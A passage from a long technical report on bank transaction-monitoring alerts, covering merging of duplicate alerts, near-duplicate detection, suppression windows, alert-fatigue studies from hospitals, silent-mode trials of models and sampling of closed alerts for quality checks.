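The same threshold also performed differently over time. When the researchers extended the evaluation to September 2025, the red alert's precision was 39% and its recall 12%. Similar drift is likely in payments, where Nahimana and Gaba point to harvests, holidays, new products and criminals who adapt. A bank therefore has to repeat its tests above and below the threshold even when it has changed nothing itself.

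## Merging duplicate alerts and repeated sources

Raising a threshold shortens the review queue but loses some true alerts. Merging repeated alerts can shorten the queue without losing true ones, as long as the merged alerts report the same thing.

Reviewers receive repeated alerts for three reasons. Suppose a newspaper reports that police have charged a café owner with fraud. Forty websites copy the article, and the bank's screening software raises an alert for each copy. The owner has also made nine cash deposits, which trigger two alerts, one from a structuring rule and one from a rule about cash-heavy businesses. The owner makes similar deposits every fortnight, so the structuring rule keeps raising new alerts.

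Suppose 40% of the invented bank's 10,395 monthly alerts are repeats, and all of those are false. Removing them leaves 6,237 alerts, and reviewers can spend about 23 minutes on each instead of 14. All 400 true alerts remain, so recall is unchanged and precision rises from 3.8% to 6.4%. The stricter threshold in the previous section allowed 33 minutes per alert but missed 50 true alerts.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that every repeat is false. If just 40 of the 4,158 removed alerts (about 1%) reported a new violation, the bank would lose a tenth of its 400 true alerts. Reviewers who used to recognise 70% of true alerts would have to recognise 78% of the remaining 360 to catch as many violations as before.

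### Comparing articles

Comparing each article with every other soon becomes too slow, because ten thousand articles make about 50 million pairs. The usual shortcut is MinHash, which the search engine AltaVista first used to remove duplicate web pages from its results, according to *Deduplication in a massive clinical note dataset* (2017).

The software first cuts each article into shingles, which are overlapping runs of, say, three words. The similarity of two articles is the number of shingles they share divided by the number that appear in either. A 300-word article has 298 shingles. If a copy differs by one word in the middle, three shingles change, so the two versions share 295 of 301 different shingles and are 98% similar.

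Next, a formula called a hash function turns every shingle into a scrambled number, and the software keeps the smallest number for each article. Every shingle in the two articles is equally likely to produce the smallest number overall, and the two kept numbers match only if the shingle that produced it appears in both articles. The chance of a match therefore equals the similarity. Repeating this with 100 different hash functions gives each article a signature of 100 numbers, and the share that match estimates the similarity.

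Finally, the software divides each signature into bands, for example 20 bands of five numbers, and compares two articles only if they agree on a whole band. For articles with similarity *s*, the chance of a comparison is

1 − (1 − *s*⁵)²⁰

Software that combines MinHash with locality-sensitive hashing can be set to select over 99.9% of article pairs that are 80% similar for comparison, but only about 5% of pairs that are 30% similar, so it finds nearly all close copies while skipping most other pairs. *RETSim* (2023) describes this combination as the most common method of near-duplicate detection for more than two decades.

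MinHash works less well on messy text because each garbled word spoils three shingles. If one word in ten is wrong, the similarity of two otherwise identical articles falls to about 55%. The alternative is an embedding, a list of numbers produced by a neural network that is trained to give copies similar lists. *Noise-Robust De-Duplication at Scale* (2022) tested several methods on 27,210 historical news-wire documents containing 122,876 hand-labelled duplicate pairs. On other collections, its neural model found many near-copies that hashing had missed, and it could process ten million articles on one graphics card within hours. However, *RETSim*, which introduces a newer model, claims that no earlier embedding had consistently outperformed MinHash.

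Similarity scores don't show which words matter. If a later version of an article replaces "charged" with "cleared", the two versions are still 98% similar, and a bank that discards the later one as a duplicate won't have a record that the person was cleared.

### Matching people and events

Before merging two articles about the café owner, the bank has to know that they name the same person. Deciding whether two records refer to the same person or company is called entity resolution. The standard method, which the statisticians Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter set out in 1969, compares the records field by field. For each field, it divides the chance that the records would agree if they belong to the same person by the chance that they would agree if they belong to different people.

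Suppose an article names a man charged with fraud, and the bank knows he is one of its million customers. Before the software compares any details, each customer has a one-in-a-million chance of being him. The software then finds a customer whose details match the article. The percentages below are invented.

| Field that agrees | Chance if same person | Chance if different people | Ratio | Probability of a match so far |
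|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full name | 90% | 0.01% | 9,000 | 0.9% |
| Year of birth | 95% | 2% | 47.5 | 30% |
| City | 80% | 5% | 16 | 87% |

The name alone is weak evidence, because about 100 other customers share it. If the city had not matched, the probability would have fallen from 30% to about 8%. Multiplying the ratios assumes that the fields are independent, so the score will be too high if the name is especially common in that city. Banks can merge records that score above one cut-off, keep those below a second, lower cut-off separate, and send the rest to a person.

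Once the software has matched two alerts to the same customer, it can merge them if they cite the same transactions. The merged alert should list every rule that fired, so that the reviewer investigates each possible problem.

### Grouping alerts into episodes

The usual tool for a continuing condition is a suppression window, a period after an alert during which the monitor raises no further alerts about the same subject. Hospitals have studied these windows more closely than banks have.

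Boulanger (2026), in *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support*, describes a system that scores intensive-care patients every five minutes, so a single two-hour deterioration could raise 24 alerts. Boulanger's remedy groups the scores into episodes:

- The first score above the threshold opens an episode and raises an alert.
- Later high scores raise no alert unless the risk climbs well above its opening level, and a limit on these repeat alerts prevents a slowly rising score from producing a stream of them.
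- After a clinician acknowledges the alert, the system stays silent until the risk either escalates or subsides.
- The episode closes once the score has stayed below the threshold for a sustained period, so a score that hovers around the threshold does not keep opening new episodes.

Boulanger replayed stored data from 3,514 intensive-care stays through these rules. At a threshold with about 90% recall, alerts fell from 21.2 to 2.1 per patient per day. At a much higher threshold, they fell by 56%, from 0.14 to 0.06. The rules didn't change the model's predictions, so Boulanger warns against presenting the reduction as an improvement in the model. The replay also can't show whether clinicians would respond more carefully to the remaining alerts.

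Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, studied version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model on 227,091 patient encounters in four US health systems. The model warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They simulated a simpler rule that silenced the model for eight hours after every alert. This greatly reduced the number of alerts, but precision stayed low.

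That is expected when a window removes both true and false alerts. In the invented bank, precision rises only because every repeat is a false alert. If 40% of the true alerts were also repeats, removing all the repeats would leave precision at 3.8%, although reviewers would still have nine more minutes for each alert.

Lengthening a suppression window can also fail to reduce alerts. In *Seeking the right time for venous thromboembolism prophylaxis alerts*, Ethan Kuperman and colleagues at the University of Iowa tested this on a live alert about preventing blood clots. Clinicians could initially postpone the alert for one hour, and the hospital extended this to two hours and then three. There were 168 alerts per 100 admissions with the one-hour delay and 176 with the three-hour delay, a difference that was not statistically significant. The share of patients receiving preventive drugs did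 not change either.

The suppression window covered only repeat alerts to the same clinician about the same patient, which made up 32% of the alerts. On average, four clinicians received the alert for each patient, so postponing it for one did not postpone it for the others. A bank that suppresses repeat alerts by account could have the same problem with a customer who has four accounts.

The window must also be longer than the interval between scores. In *Machine Learning-Based Prediction of Critical Deterioration in the PICU*, a study of children's intensive care, a 12-hour window made no difference when the model scored patients every 12 hours. A bank that runs a rule once a month would likewise gain nothing from a 30-day window.

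### What counts as one alert

Merging changes the number of alerts, so it can change a monitor's reported precision even if the monitor has not improved. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on the same sepsis model, using 31,951 hospital stays in the Boston area. Sepsis occurred in 3.3% of the stays.

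| Unit counted | Precision | False alerts per true alert |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital stay | 14.5% | 6 |
| Prediction | about 4% | 24 |

Counting by stay shows how many flagged patients develop sepsis, and counts each patient once however often the model flags them. To count by prediction, the researchers took the highest recent score every hour and checked whether sepsis began within the next eight hours. This is closer to what a nurse experiences, but it treats an alert ten hours before sepsis as false, even though that warning might be useful. Wong and colleagues found a similar gap. Precision was 13% to 26% per encounter but only 2% to 4% per prediction when sepsis had to begin within four hours.

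In a bank, precision can instead be higher per alert than per customer. Suppose one money launderer triggers 12 alerts and 24 innocent customers trigger one each. Precision is 33% per alert but only 4% per customer. Merging the launderer's alerts into one would lower the monitor's per-alert precision to 4%, although reviewers would have less to read and would miss nothing. A bank comparing two monitors therefore needs to count alerts the same way for both.

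Violations also need to be counted consistently. *P-WIN deployment*, another study of children's intensive care, ignored further deteriorations within 24 hours of a patient's first one. Otherwise, one long decline could have counted as several successes for the model. A bank that counts each of a launderer's transfers as a separate violation can inflate its recall in the same way.

### Whether repeats make people stop reading

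Merging duplicate alerts would be worthwhile just for the time it saves. It would be more valuable if duplicates also made reviewers careless about other alerts, and the best evidence on this comes from studies of doctors and nurses.

In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) analysed records from 2010 to mid-2013 for 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. The clinicians received almost 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. For the typical clinician, 26% of reminders and 32% of drug warnings were repeats of alerts the clinician had already received for the same patient that year.

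Clinicians were 10% less likely to accept a reminder for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that were repeats, and 30% less likely for each additional reminder per visit. These are relative changes, so a 10% reduction would lower a 20% acceptance rate to 18%. The number of patients or visits made no difference, which suggests that general busyness was not the cause. Clinicians accepted under 1% of drug warnings, too few to learn much about them from the study.

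These figures don't prove that repeats cause clinicians to ignore reminders. An ignored reminder is likely to come back, so clinicians who accept fewer reminders will tend to see more repeats. Ancker and colleagues also did not check which reminders the clinicians were right to reject.

The researchers separately tested whether people become less responsive to a new alert over time. Acceptance peaked early and then fell for only one of six new reminders, the one for flu vaccination, and patients seen later in the season had probably been vaccinated elsewhere.

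In *Habit and Automaticity in Medical Alert Override*, Wang, Goh and colleagues (2022) followed 1,152 physicians in Singapore who received a new alert about patients with long-term urinary catheters. The alert reappeared every time a physician opened the patient's record until somebody acted on it. Physicians dismissed 91% of the 66,049 alerts, and their average response time fell from 5.9 seconds on first exposure to 2.4 seconds on the sixtieth. The more consistently physicians had dismissed the alert before, the more likely they were to dismiss it again.

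Quick dismissal alone is weak evidence of carelessness, because people read familiar messages faster. A patient who needed the catheter on Monday may still need it on Tuesday, in which case dismissing the alert again would be correct. Timing may also have contributed, since clinicians interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* reported quickly dismissing alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's chart for another purpose. Still, clinicians dismissed 13% of the catheter alerts in under a second, which is hardly enough time to read them.

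A more recent study suggests that repeated alerts may simply be less relevant. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (Massmann, Petry et al., 2025) examined 2,361 warnings that a patient's genes could make certain painkillers riskier. Clinicians accepted 96% of warnings for patients who had not taken these drugs before. They accepted 71% when the last prescription was more than 409 days old and 25% when it was newer. Once the analysis accounted for earlier use of the drugs, the number of warnings no longer predicted rejection.

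Clinicians may reasonably have thought that a patient who had already taken the drug safely could continue. But patients with an earlier prescription had often triggered an earlier warning, so adjusting for past drug use may also have hidden some of the effect of repeated warnings.

Viswanadham, Belli and colleagues (2026) found in *Provider comments reveal barriers to EHR nudge effectiveness* that clinicians were less likely to act on a diabetes alert when other alerts appeared during the same visit. This agrees with Ancker's result on the number of reminders per visit, but the study did not test repeated alerts. People clearly accept repeated alerts less often, but it is uncertain how much of this is fatigue and how much is good judgement. None of these studies involved bank reviewers.

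### Merging too much

Merging alerts can hide new information. U.S. Bank, whose alert caps the previous section described, also blocked new alerts on an account for 90 days after an alert. According to FinCEN, the block applied no matter how suspicious the later activity was, and whether or not the earlier alert had led to a suspicious activity report. In 2013, a limited review of three monitoring rules concluded that the 90-day block had suppressed about 6,888 "productive" alerts.

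Under such a rule, if a reviewer closed an alert on the café's deposits in January, even by mistake, the owner could send a large sum abroad in February without triggering a new alert.

The 6,888 alerts do not mean 6,888 missed reports, because several alerts can lead to one report.

Tuttle and colleagues found a similar danger over a much shorter period. They modelled a rule that muted the sepsis model for eight hours after each alert, and measured how well the model separated patients who were about to develop sepsis from those who were not. Muting lowered the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve from 0.62 to 0.53, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

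They think early false alerts were silencing later, more useful ones. This is plausible because 13.6% of predictions crossed the threshold in the first two hours of a stay, compared with less than 3% afterwards, so many muted periods would have begun soon after admission. But 72% of sepsis cases also began within the first 12 hours. Muting might do less harm in a hospital than in a bank, because nurses keep seeing their patients with or without an alert.

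### Merging too little

Copies of one report can look like independent confirmation if a bank fails to merge them. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 1% chance that a café owner is laundering money, and that a damaging news report is four times as likely to appear if this is true. One report should raise the probability to about 4%. Five independent reports should raise it to about 91%, because each one multiplies the odds by four. But if all five repeat the same police statement, the probability should still be about 4%.

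Alerts from several rules can mislead reviewers when they are based on the same transactions. For example, a structuring rule, a cash-business rule and a machine-learning score may all fire because of the same nine deposits, so the reviewer sees three warnings but has only one set of facts to assess.

Text comparison will find an article that keeps most of the original wording, but a journalist can rewrite the police statement completely without adding any evidence. The bank also has to check whom each article cites, when the claim first appeared and whether the article contains any new details. Two reporters who investigated separately provide some independent confirmation, even if their articles describe the same event.

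A bank can group articles by event to save reading time but count the evidence by original source. The file might show "12 articles, 2 independent sources". If a language model writes the summary, it should receive those counts as well as the articles. Otherwise, it could easily describe an event with 12 links as "widely reported".

### When to reopen a case

A suppression rule is safer if it depends on what has changed as well as how much time has passed. At a minimum, the software should raise a new alert when the amount, the people involved or the allegation changes.

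| What changes | Example | What the earlier review did not settle |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | The café's cash deposits rise from $85,000 to $130,000 a fortnight | Whether the café could earn that much |
| Party | The owner starts sending money to a company abroad | Who owns the company and why it receives the money |
| Allegation | A news report about unpaid tax becomes one about drug trafficking | Whether the deposits could come from drug sales |

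The software should compare new facts with those at the last human review, even if it has suppressed alerts since then. Suppose it reopens a case when deposits rise by 50%, and the café's deposits grow by 10% a month. If it compares each month with the previous one, it will never reopen the case, although deposits will triple in a year. If it compares each month with the amount the reviewer last saw, it will reopen it in the fifth month.

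The window should also begin only after someone has made a decision on the first alert. Until then, the software can add new facts to the open alert and move it up the queue if they make it more serious. Every merged item should remain in the file, so a reviewer who discovers that two customers share a name can separate their records.

Before adopting a suppression rule, a bank can run a year of old alerts through it and list the ones it would have suppressed. The bank should closely review any that led to a suspicious activity report, because they may reveal a kind of change the rule fails to recognise. This test cannot find true alerts that reviewers wrongly closed, so investigators should also re-examine some of the suppressed alerts that did not lead to a report.

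## Running a monitor silently before its alerts are shown

In a silent-mode trial, also called shadow mode, the monitor runs on live data, but the people who would act on its alerts don't see them. The trial tests whether the bank's systems feed the monitor the right data and whether customers still behave as they did. Replaying old alerts can't test either, because it only shows how a new rule or model would have handled last year's customers. Hospitals have published far more about silent-mode trials than banks have, so most of the evidence here is medical.

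### How a silent trial works

Suppose the invented bank buys a new monitor. The old monitor keeps sending alerts to the reviewers while the new one processes the same payments on the same day. The software stores every alert the new monitor raises, along with its time, score and underlying data. Later, a few investigators who do no ordinary review label a random sample of the stored alerts as true or false.

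These labels have to be independent of the monitor. Investigators should see the customer's records without the score, and their sample should include some items that the monitor did not flag, or they will know that every item is an alert. The bank also has to judge both monitors by the same standard. Suppose both monitors flag the same 400 violations in a month. Ordinary reviewers recognise 70% of the old monitor's true alerts and record 280 violations. If the careful investigators recognise 95% of the new monitor's, they record 380, and the new monitor appears to catch 36% more violations although both flagged the same ones.

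Before the trial starts, the bank writes down the threshold and the results that would justify a launch. Otherwise, a team that has spent a year on a model can usually find some measure on which the model did well. The invented bank might set limits like these.

| What the bank measures | Labels needed? | Launch only if |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts per month | No | 4,800 or fewer, which allows 30 minutes for each |
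| Payments with a missing or unknown transaction code | No | under 0.1% on every day of the trial |
| Precision | Yes | at least 5% |
| Recall on known past violations | Yes, from earlier cases | at least 75% |

Alert volume and missing data can be checked from the first day of a silent run, before anyone has labelled any items. Problems with these are also the most likely to overwhelm reviewers. If a fault raised the share of innocent items flagged from 1% to 3%, reviewers would receive about 30,400 alerts a month instead of 10,395. They would have under five minutes for each alert, and only 1.3% of them would be true.

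Reviewers who first use a new monitor during a flood like that may get used to dismissing its alerts, as the students in the chemical plant experiment and the physicians in Singapore did. They may keep dismissing them after the bank has fixed the fault, though neither study tested whether people start to trust an alarm again once it is repaired.

### A model that flagged every kidney

A trial at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto found a fault that earlier testing had missed. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) evaluated a model that reads ultrasound images of infants with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney due to poor drainage. Some cases resolve without treatment, while others need surgery to remove an obstruction. Doctors may need years of scans and some painful tests to tell them apart.

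The team had tested the model on a random fifth of the original data, where its area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) was 0.90. The AUC, which Tuttle and colleagues also used for the sepsis model, is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen obstructed kidney higher than a randomly chosen unobstructed one. Guessing would give 0.5.

From August to December 2020, researchers ran the model on new patients' scans and recorded its predictions but did not show them to the clinicians, who treated the children as usual. A kidney counted as obstructed if the child later had surgery for it. Because the surgeons had not seen the predictions, the model could not influence which kidneys were counted as obstructed.

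The AUC fell to 0.50, with a confidence interval of 0.50 to 0.50, which suggests that the model gave nearly every kidney the same score. At the threshold the team had already chosen, which aimed to catch 90% of obstructions, the model flagged all 523 kidneys.

The main cause was the file format. The original images were JPEG files, which discard some detail to save space, and the new ones were PNG files, which keep it. When the team converted the new images to JPEGs before running the model, the AUC rose to 0.85. The researchers also considered other explanations, including that the new patients were younger and more of their obstructed kidneys were on the right side, but adding age and side to the model raised the AUC only to 0.51.

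That figure comes from the same patients whose scans revealed the fault, so it is not an independent test. The team therefore retrained the model on both sets of patients and ran a second silent trial.

| Test data | AUC | Obstructed kidneys flagged | Other kidneys flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the original data | 0.90 | 92% | 31% |
| First silent trial | 0.50 | 100% | 100% |
| First silent trial, after the repair | 0.85 | 98% | 68% |
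| Second silent trial, after retraining | 0.91 | 97% | 46% |

The last column matters most to anyone who would have to deal with the alerts. After the repair, the AUC was almost back to its old level, but the model still flagged more than twice as many unobstructed kidneys as the team had expected from the original test. It flagged about three-quarters of all kidneys, obstructed and unobstructed combined. The AUC doesn't measure this because it depends only on the order of the scores. If every score rises by the same amount, the AUC stays the same but the number of alerts goes up.

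More testing on the old data would not have found the fault, because those images were all JPEGs. A bank could have a similar problem if its payment system changed the code for cash deposits. A structuring rule that searched for the old code would stop raising alerts, and reviewers would be unlikely to report the missing ones.

Most losses in live use are smaller. *DEPLOYR* (Corbin, Maclay and colleagues, 2023) describes software that runs models inside the patient record system at Stanford's hospital. The researchers tested it silently for five weeks with 12 models that predict whether a laboratory result will be abnormal. All 12 had an AUC between 0.01 and 0.08 lower on live data than on past records. The researchers suggest that patients may have changed, the live and research databases may not have matched perfectly, and some data in the old records may not be available at the moment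 of prediction.

A bank could easily make the last of these mistakes. Suppose a model learns from each customer's risk rating, and the bank raises that rating after filing a suspicious activity report. Suspected launderers have high ratings in the old records, so the model looks excellent when tested on those records. In live use, it has to score customers before anyone suspects them, when their ratings are still ordinary.

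The Stanford trial cost less than $300 in computing charges. Labeling was also inexpensive, because the laboratory reported the true result of every test soon afterwards. A bank would pay little more for computing, but it would need investigators to produce its labels.

### Choosing settings for chest X-rays

Seven hospital trusts in Greater Manchester used a silent trial to help configure software that looks for 124 findings on chest X-rays. They had to choose which findings would send an X-ray to the front of the queue for reading. In *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, Bramley, Sharman and colleagues (2026) ran the software silently on 13,802 X-rays that family doctors had requested in June and July 2024. They also ran it on X-rays from 1,282 patients with confirmed lung cancer.

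| Findings that give an X-ray priority | X-rays flagged | Recall | Estimated precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 that were over five times as common in the cancer patients | 10.8% | 90.8% | 8.4% |
| 32 chosen by clinicians | 21.6% | 95.9% | 4.4% |
| All 41 candidates | 37.9% | 97.3% | 2.6% |

The clinicians chose the list of 32 findings. Over the two months, it flags about 1,500 more X-rays than the shortest list and catches an estimated seven more cancers. A bank would consider seven more detections a poor result from 1,500 investigations. In Manchester the flag only changes the order in which staff read the X-rays, so an extra false alert adds much less work.

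Of the figures in the table, the precision is the least certain. Checking thousands of patients for cancer would have taken a great deal of work, so the researchers assumed that 1% of them had a cancer visible on the X-ray, in line with earlier audits. Precision then follows from

precision = base rate × recall ÷ share of items flagged

For the 32 findings, precision is 1% × 95.9% ÷ 21.6%, or 4.4%. The researchers tried base rates from 0.5% to 2% and found that the share of cancer-free patients left unflagged hardly changed. But precision would range from 2.2% to 8.9%, because it rises in proportion to the base rate. The recall may also be too high, because a radiologist had already reported the abnormality in each of the 1,282 patients. Some of the researchers work for the software's vendor.

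A bank has to label alerts because it has no base rate for money laundering like the one hospitals can take from cancer registries and audits.

### What the labels cost

The number of labels depends on how precise the answer has to be. For a margin of error *m* and an expected precision *p*, the usual formula at 95% confidence is

alerts to label = 1.96² × *p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *m*²

The invented bank's current monitor has a precision of about 3.85%. If the bank expects similar precision from the new monitor and wants to estimate it to within one percentage point, it needs about 1,420 labelled alerts (3.84 × 0.0385 × 0.9615 ÷ 0.0001). At 30 minutes each, labelling them would take 710 hours, about 30% of the team's 2,400 hours a month.

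A margin of one percentage point still leaves a range for precision from 2.85% to 4.85%, or from 34 false alerts for every true one to 20. Halving the margin would take four times as many labels, about 5,700. A margin of two points would need only 355 labels, but the bank could then hardly tell a precision of 2% from one of nearly 6%.

The formula also assumes that every label is right. If the investigators recognise only 90% of the true alerts, their estimate will be about a tenth too low, and a larger sample won't correct it.

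The bank can't learn from labelled alerts about violations that the monitor missed. To estimate how many it misses, the bank could run known past cases through the new monitor, as Manchester did. About 250 cases would be enough to measure a recall of 80% to within five percentage points. But the bank knows about these cases because its old methods caught them, so the result may not hold for schemes that nobody has noticed yet.

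Finding out which of two monitors is better takes less work. In a parallel run, where both monitors read the same payments, they face the same violations, so

recall of the new monitor ÷ recall of the old one = true alerts from the new monitor ÷ true alerts from the old one

Investigators can learn which monitor catches more violations without knowing the total number of violations. They need to label only the alerts that one monitor raised and the other didn't. If 90 of the alerts that only the new monitor raised in a month are true, and 40 of those that only the old one raised are true, the new monitor caught 50 more violations that month.

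It isn't obvious how long a trial should last. Stanford's lasted five weeks, Manchester's two months and the first kidney trial five months. A bank that runs its rules once a month would get only one batch of alerts from a one-month trial and learn nothing about how the monitor performs at Christmas. Longer trials are also more likely to reveal drift, a gradual change in the data that makes a model less accurate. But detecting drift from labels is slow, because two monthly samples of 1,420 alerts would have to differ by about 1.4 percentage points before the bank could rule out chance. Corbin and colleagues also track the distribution of the model's inputs and predictions over time, which a bank can do every day without labelling anything.

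### What hidden alerts cannot show

Nobody reads the alerts in a silent trial, so the trial can't measure the reviewer hit rate, the share of true alerts that reviewers recognise. A monitor can therefore pass every test in the trial and still lower end-to-end detection. Suppose the old monitor has a recall of 70% and reviewers recognise 80% of its true alerts, so together they catch 56% of violations. The new monitor has a recall of 80%, but it also attaches risk labels, and reviewers accept "low risk" so readily that their hit rate falls to 65%. Together they catch only 52% of violations, although the new monitor looked clearly better in the trial.

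Researchers have paid little attention to this gap. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* (*Nature Health*, 2026; corresponding author Lana Tikhomirov) found 891 articles from 2015 to 2025, 75 of which met its definition of a silent trial. The overwhelming majority reported technical measures such as AUC and precision. Far fewer checked the model's outputs against what was true of the clinic's patients, and there was relatively little discussion of how people would interact with the tools.

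Hospitals have no formal guidelines to follow, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026). An international project called CANAIRI is developing some. Its leader, Melissa McCradden, who also worked on the kidney trial, wants silent trials to become a mandatory step in adopting medical AI.

Some questions about how people will use and respond to a monitor can be answered while its alerts are still hidden. The kidney team found that an untrained user could get a prediction in under a minute, designed the screen with clinicians and patient representatives, and asked families how they felt about the use of AI. Problems with judgement tend to appear later. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 18 studies of medical AI after development. The problems it found included signs of automation bias,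 extra work for staff, and AI reasoning that did not match its conclusion. It also found little evidence from tools in live use, so it is hard to tell how common such problems are.

A bank could use a rehearsal before launch to check whether reviewers defer to the monitor. The bank's 1,420 labelled alerts would include about 55 true ones. Reviewers could judge these, mixed with false alerts, with the monitor's verdict visible on a random half. If they miss more true alerts when they can see a wrong verdict than when it is hidden, they are deferring to it. However, a rehearsal can't reproduce months of false alerts, and reviewers may look harder when they know it is a test.

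### Showing the alerts to some reviewers first

A bank can measure fatigue only by letting people work with the alerts. The cautious way is a staged release, in which one team gets the new alerts first and the others follow if nothing goes wrong. This limits the damage from a bad monitor, but the first team is often made up of enthusiasts, and their results may not apply to everyone else. If the bank chooses the order at random instead, it can fairly compare the teams that have started with those still waiting.

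The software at Stanford can also decide at random whether to display a model's output. If a bank hides the output on a random half of its alerts and the same reviewers handle both halves, any difference in their decisions shows how much the output influences them. This comparison will miss fatigue, because reviewers worn out by the new monitor will be just as tired when they reach an alert without the output. To detect fatigue, the bank has to randomly assign reviewers or teams to the new alerts and keep them there for months.

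To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the hit rate from 80% to 70%, such a trial needs each group to judge about 290 true alerts, and more if members of a team tend to make the same mistakes. The bank must also know which alerts were true. At a precision of 3.85%, finding 580 true alerts would mean carefully re-reviewing about 15,000 alerts. Adding known true cases to both groups' queues would take much less work.

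Banks that would rather not randomise can use the risk labels they display to estimate how labels affect reviewers' decisions. Suppose a bank calls scores up to 40 "low" and scores from 41 "medium". Alerts that score 40 and 41 are almost equally likely to be true, so if reviewers escalate 3% of the alerts at 40 and 7% of those at 41, most of the gap probably comes from the label. This is a regression discontinuity design, which Corbin and colleagues suggest for models whose output appears only above a threshold. It measures the label's effect only for alerts near the threshold, not for an alert that scores 5.

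### When a silent monitor finds a crime

Detailed public accounts of parallel runs in banks, with alert counts, independent labels and launch criteria, are hard to find. If OCBC's analysts had judged a month of hidden money-mule alerts without the written narratives, for example, the bank would know how much of the 89% precision was due to the model.

One reason for caution may be that a silent trial can create legal duties for a bank. The Manchester hospitals kept reading X-rays as usual, so hiding the software's flags did not reduce patients' care. But a bank customer flagged only by the silent monitor may get no review at all. If an investigator labels that alert and finds grounds to suspect a crime, the bank has those grounds too, and US banks generally have 30 days from that point to file a report. The bank would have to act on the roughly 55 true alerts in its sample, unless it had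 already reported them.

Reporting can also bias the trial. If the bank closes a launderer's account because of the new monitor, the old monitor can no longer flag that customer, even if it would have done so a week later. The comparison will then favour the new monitor unless the bank allows for the accounts it closed early.

The remaining 9,000 alerts from that month, about 345 of them true, would stay unread. Nobody would have formed a suspicion about those customers, but an examiner could reasonably ask why the bank collected the warnings and did nothing with them. The results might also show that the bank's existing monitor had been missing violations for years. U.S. Bank's tests below its alert limits later became evidence against it, so a cautious compliance officer might conclude that it is safer not to run a silent test.

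US regulators have tried to reduce this fear. In a joint statement in December 2018, FinCEN and the federal banking agencies said that if a bank tested AI monitoring and found suspicious activity its existing process had missed, they would not automatically assume that the existing process was deficient. Under the rule proposed in April 2026, FinCEN's director, when deciding whether to take action against a bank, would also consider whether it uses innovative tools such as AI that show its programme is effective. However, FinCEN's *Fact Sheet* (2026) does not mention silent trials, and Morrison Foerster was still describing the agencies' rules as proposals in late October.

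U.S. Bank erred by ignoring its test results, so a bank planning a silent trial should set aside investigators to follow up on anything it finds. If the labels show that the hidden alerts are worth reading, those investigators can review the unread ones, starting with the highest scores.

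## Checking closed alerts by sampling

A bank's records show every alert its reviewers closed, but not which closures were mistakes. Validation sampling, which compliance staff usually call quality assurance, checks for these mistakes directly by having an independent person re-review some of the closed alerts. This sampling covers only activity that raised an alert, so a bank still needs below-threshold testing to learn what its monitor missed.

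### Drawing the sample

*AML Quality Assurance*, a guide by Berkovic on the website of the vendor Sphinx, recommends sampling only closed alerts, because Level 2 reviews escalated alerts anyway, while a wrongly closed alert normally gets no further review. The guide suggests drawing three samples, one random, one weighted towards higher-risk alerts and one aimed at particular concerns, and reporting their results separately.

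The OCC's *Sampling Methodologies* (2020), a handbook for US bank examiners, explains why the results need to be separated. In one example, examiners pick 24 of a bank's 100 commercial loans, including all four in the riskiest groups, and find that the bank has misclassified five. The examiners can report five errors in 24 loans, but they can't conclude that about 21% of all the loans are misclassified, because they chose the loans by judgement. The five errors included all four of the riskiest loans and only one of the other 20.

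A bank can concentrate on risky alerts and still get a valid overall figure if it samples at random within each risk group and then weights the results:

estimated missed violations = sum, over all groups, of (alerts closed in the group × share of its sample that were missed violations)

Suppose reviewers at the invented bank from an earlier section recognise 70% of true alerts under either risk label and close every false one.

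| Label | Closed alerts | Missed violations among them | Share | Expected in a sample of 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 9,020 | 24 | 0.3% | 0.4 |
| High risk | 1,095 | 96 | 8.8% | 13.2 |

Together the two samples would contain about 14 missed violations, compared with three or four in a simple random sample of 300 closures. Without the weighting, the bank would report an error rate of 4.5% when the true rate is 1.2%. The low-risk sample has about a two-in-three chance of containing no missed violations, but the bank still needs it because reviewers may be relying on the low-risk label to close true alerts.

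Some firms also vary the sample by reviewer. Unit21's *QA*, a guide to that company's compliance software, describes checking newer analysts, and those with poor results, more often than experienced analysts with good records. This directs coaching to the analysts it is most likely to help, but carelessness in an experienced analyst will go unnoticed longest. A sample of 300 is too small to rank 20 reviewers by the violations they miss. Each would have 15 closures checked, and even at a hit rate of 70%, most reviewers would have no missed violations among their 15.

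Organisations often set the sample as a percentage. *QAF Quality Assurance Regime* (2013), written for the British police units that search records for background checks, suggests checking at least 5% of closed cases. Berkovic objects that precision depends on the number of items checked and hardly at all on their share of the total. A 5% sample of 200 alerts is ten, which is almost useless, and a 5% sample of 500,000 is 25,000, which is more than needed. According to Berkovic, no US regulator sets a minimum sample or an acceptable error rate for this work.

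### Wrong decisions and poor records

The British regime asks checkers to assess the accuracy of the result and the quality of the written reasons. A bank should score these separately too. Suppose one reviewer compares the café owner's deposits with the café's takings, checks the outgoing transfers, finds nothing wrong and writes only "cash business". Another pastes in three fluent paragraphs without opening the transfers. A checker who gives one overall mark may rate the second file higher, although the second reviewer could easily have missed a crime.

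Berkovic adds a category for defensible decisions based on incomplete evidence, and another for faults in the rule, threshold or data, which coaching can't fix. Poor records are usually much more common than missed violations, so 15 files may be enough to show that a reviewer writes bad notes, but they provide little evidence of whether that reviewer recognises launderers.

### How independent the checker is

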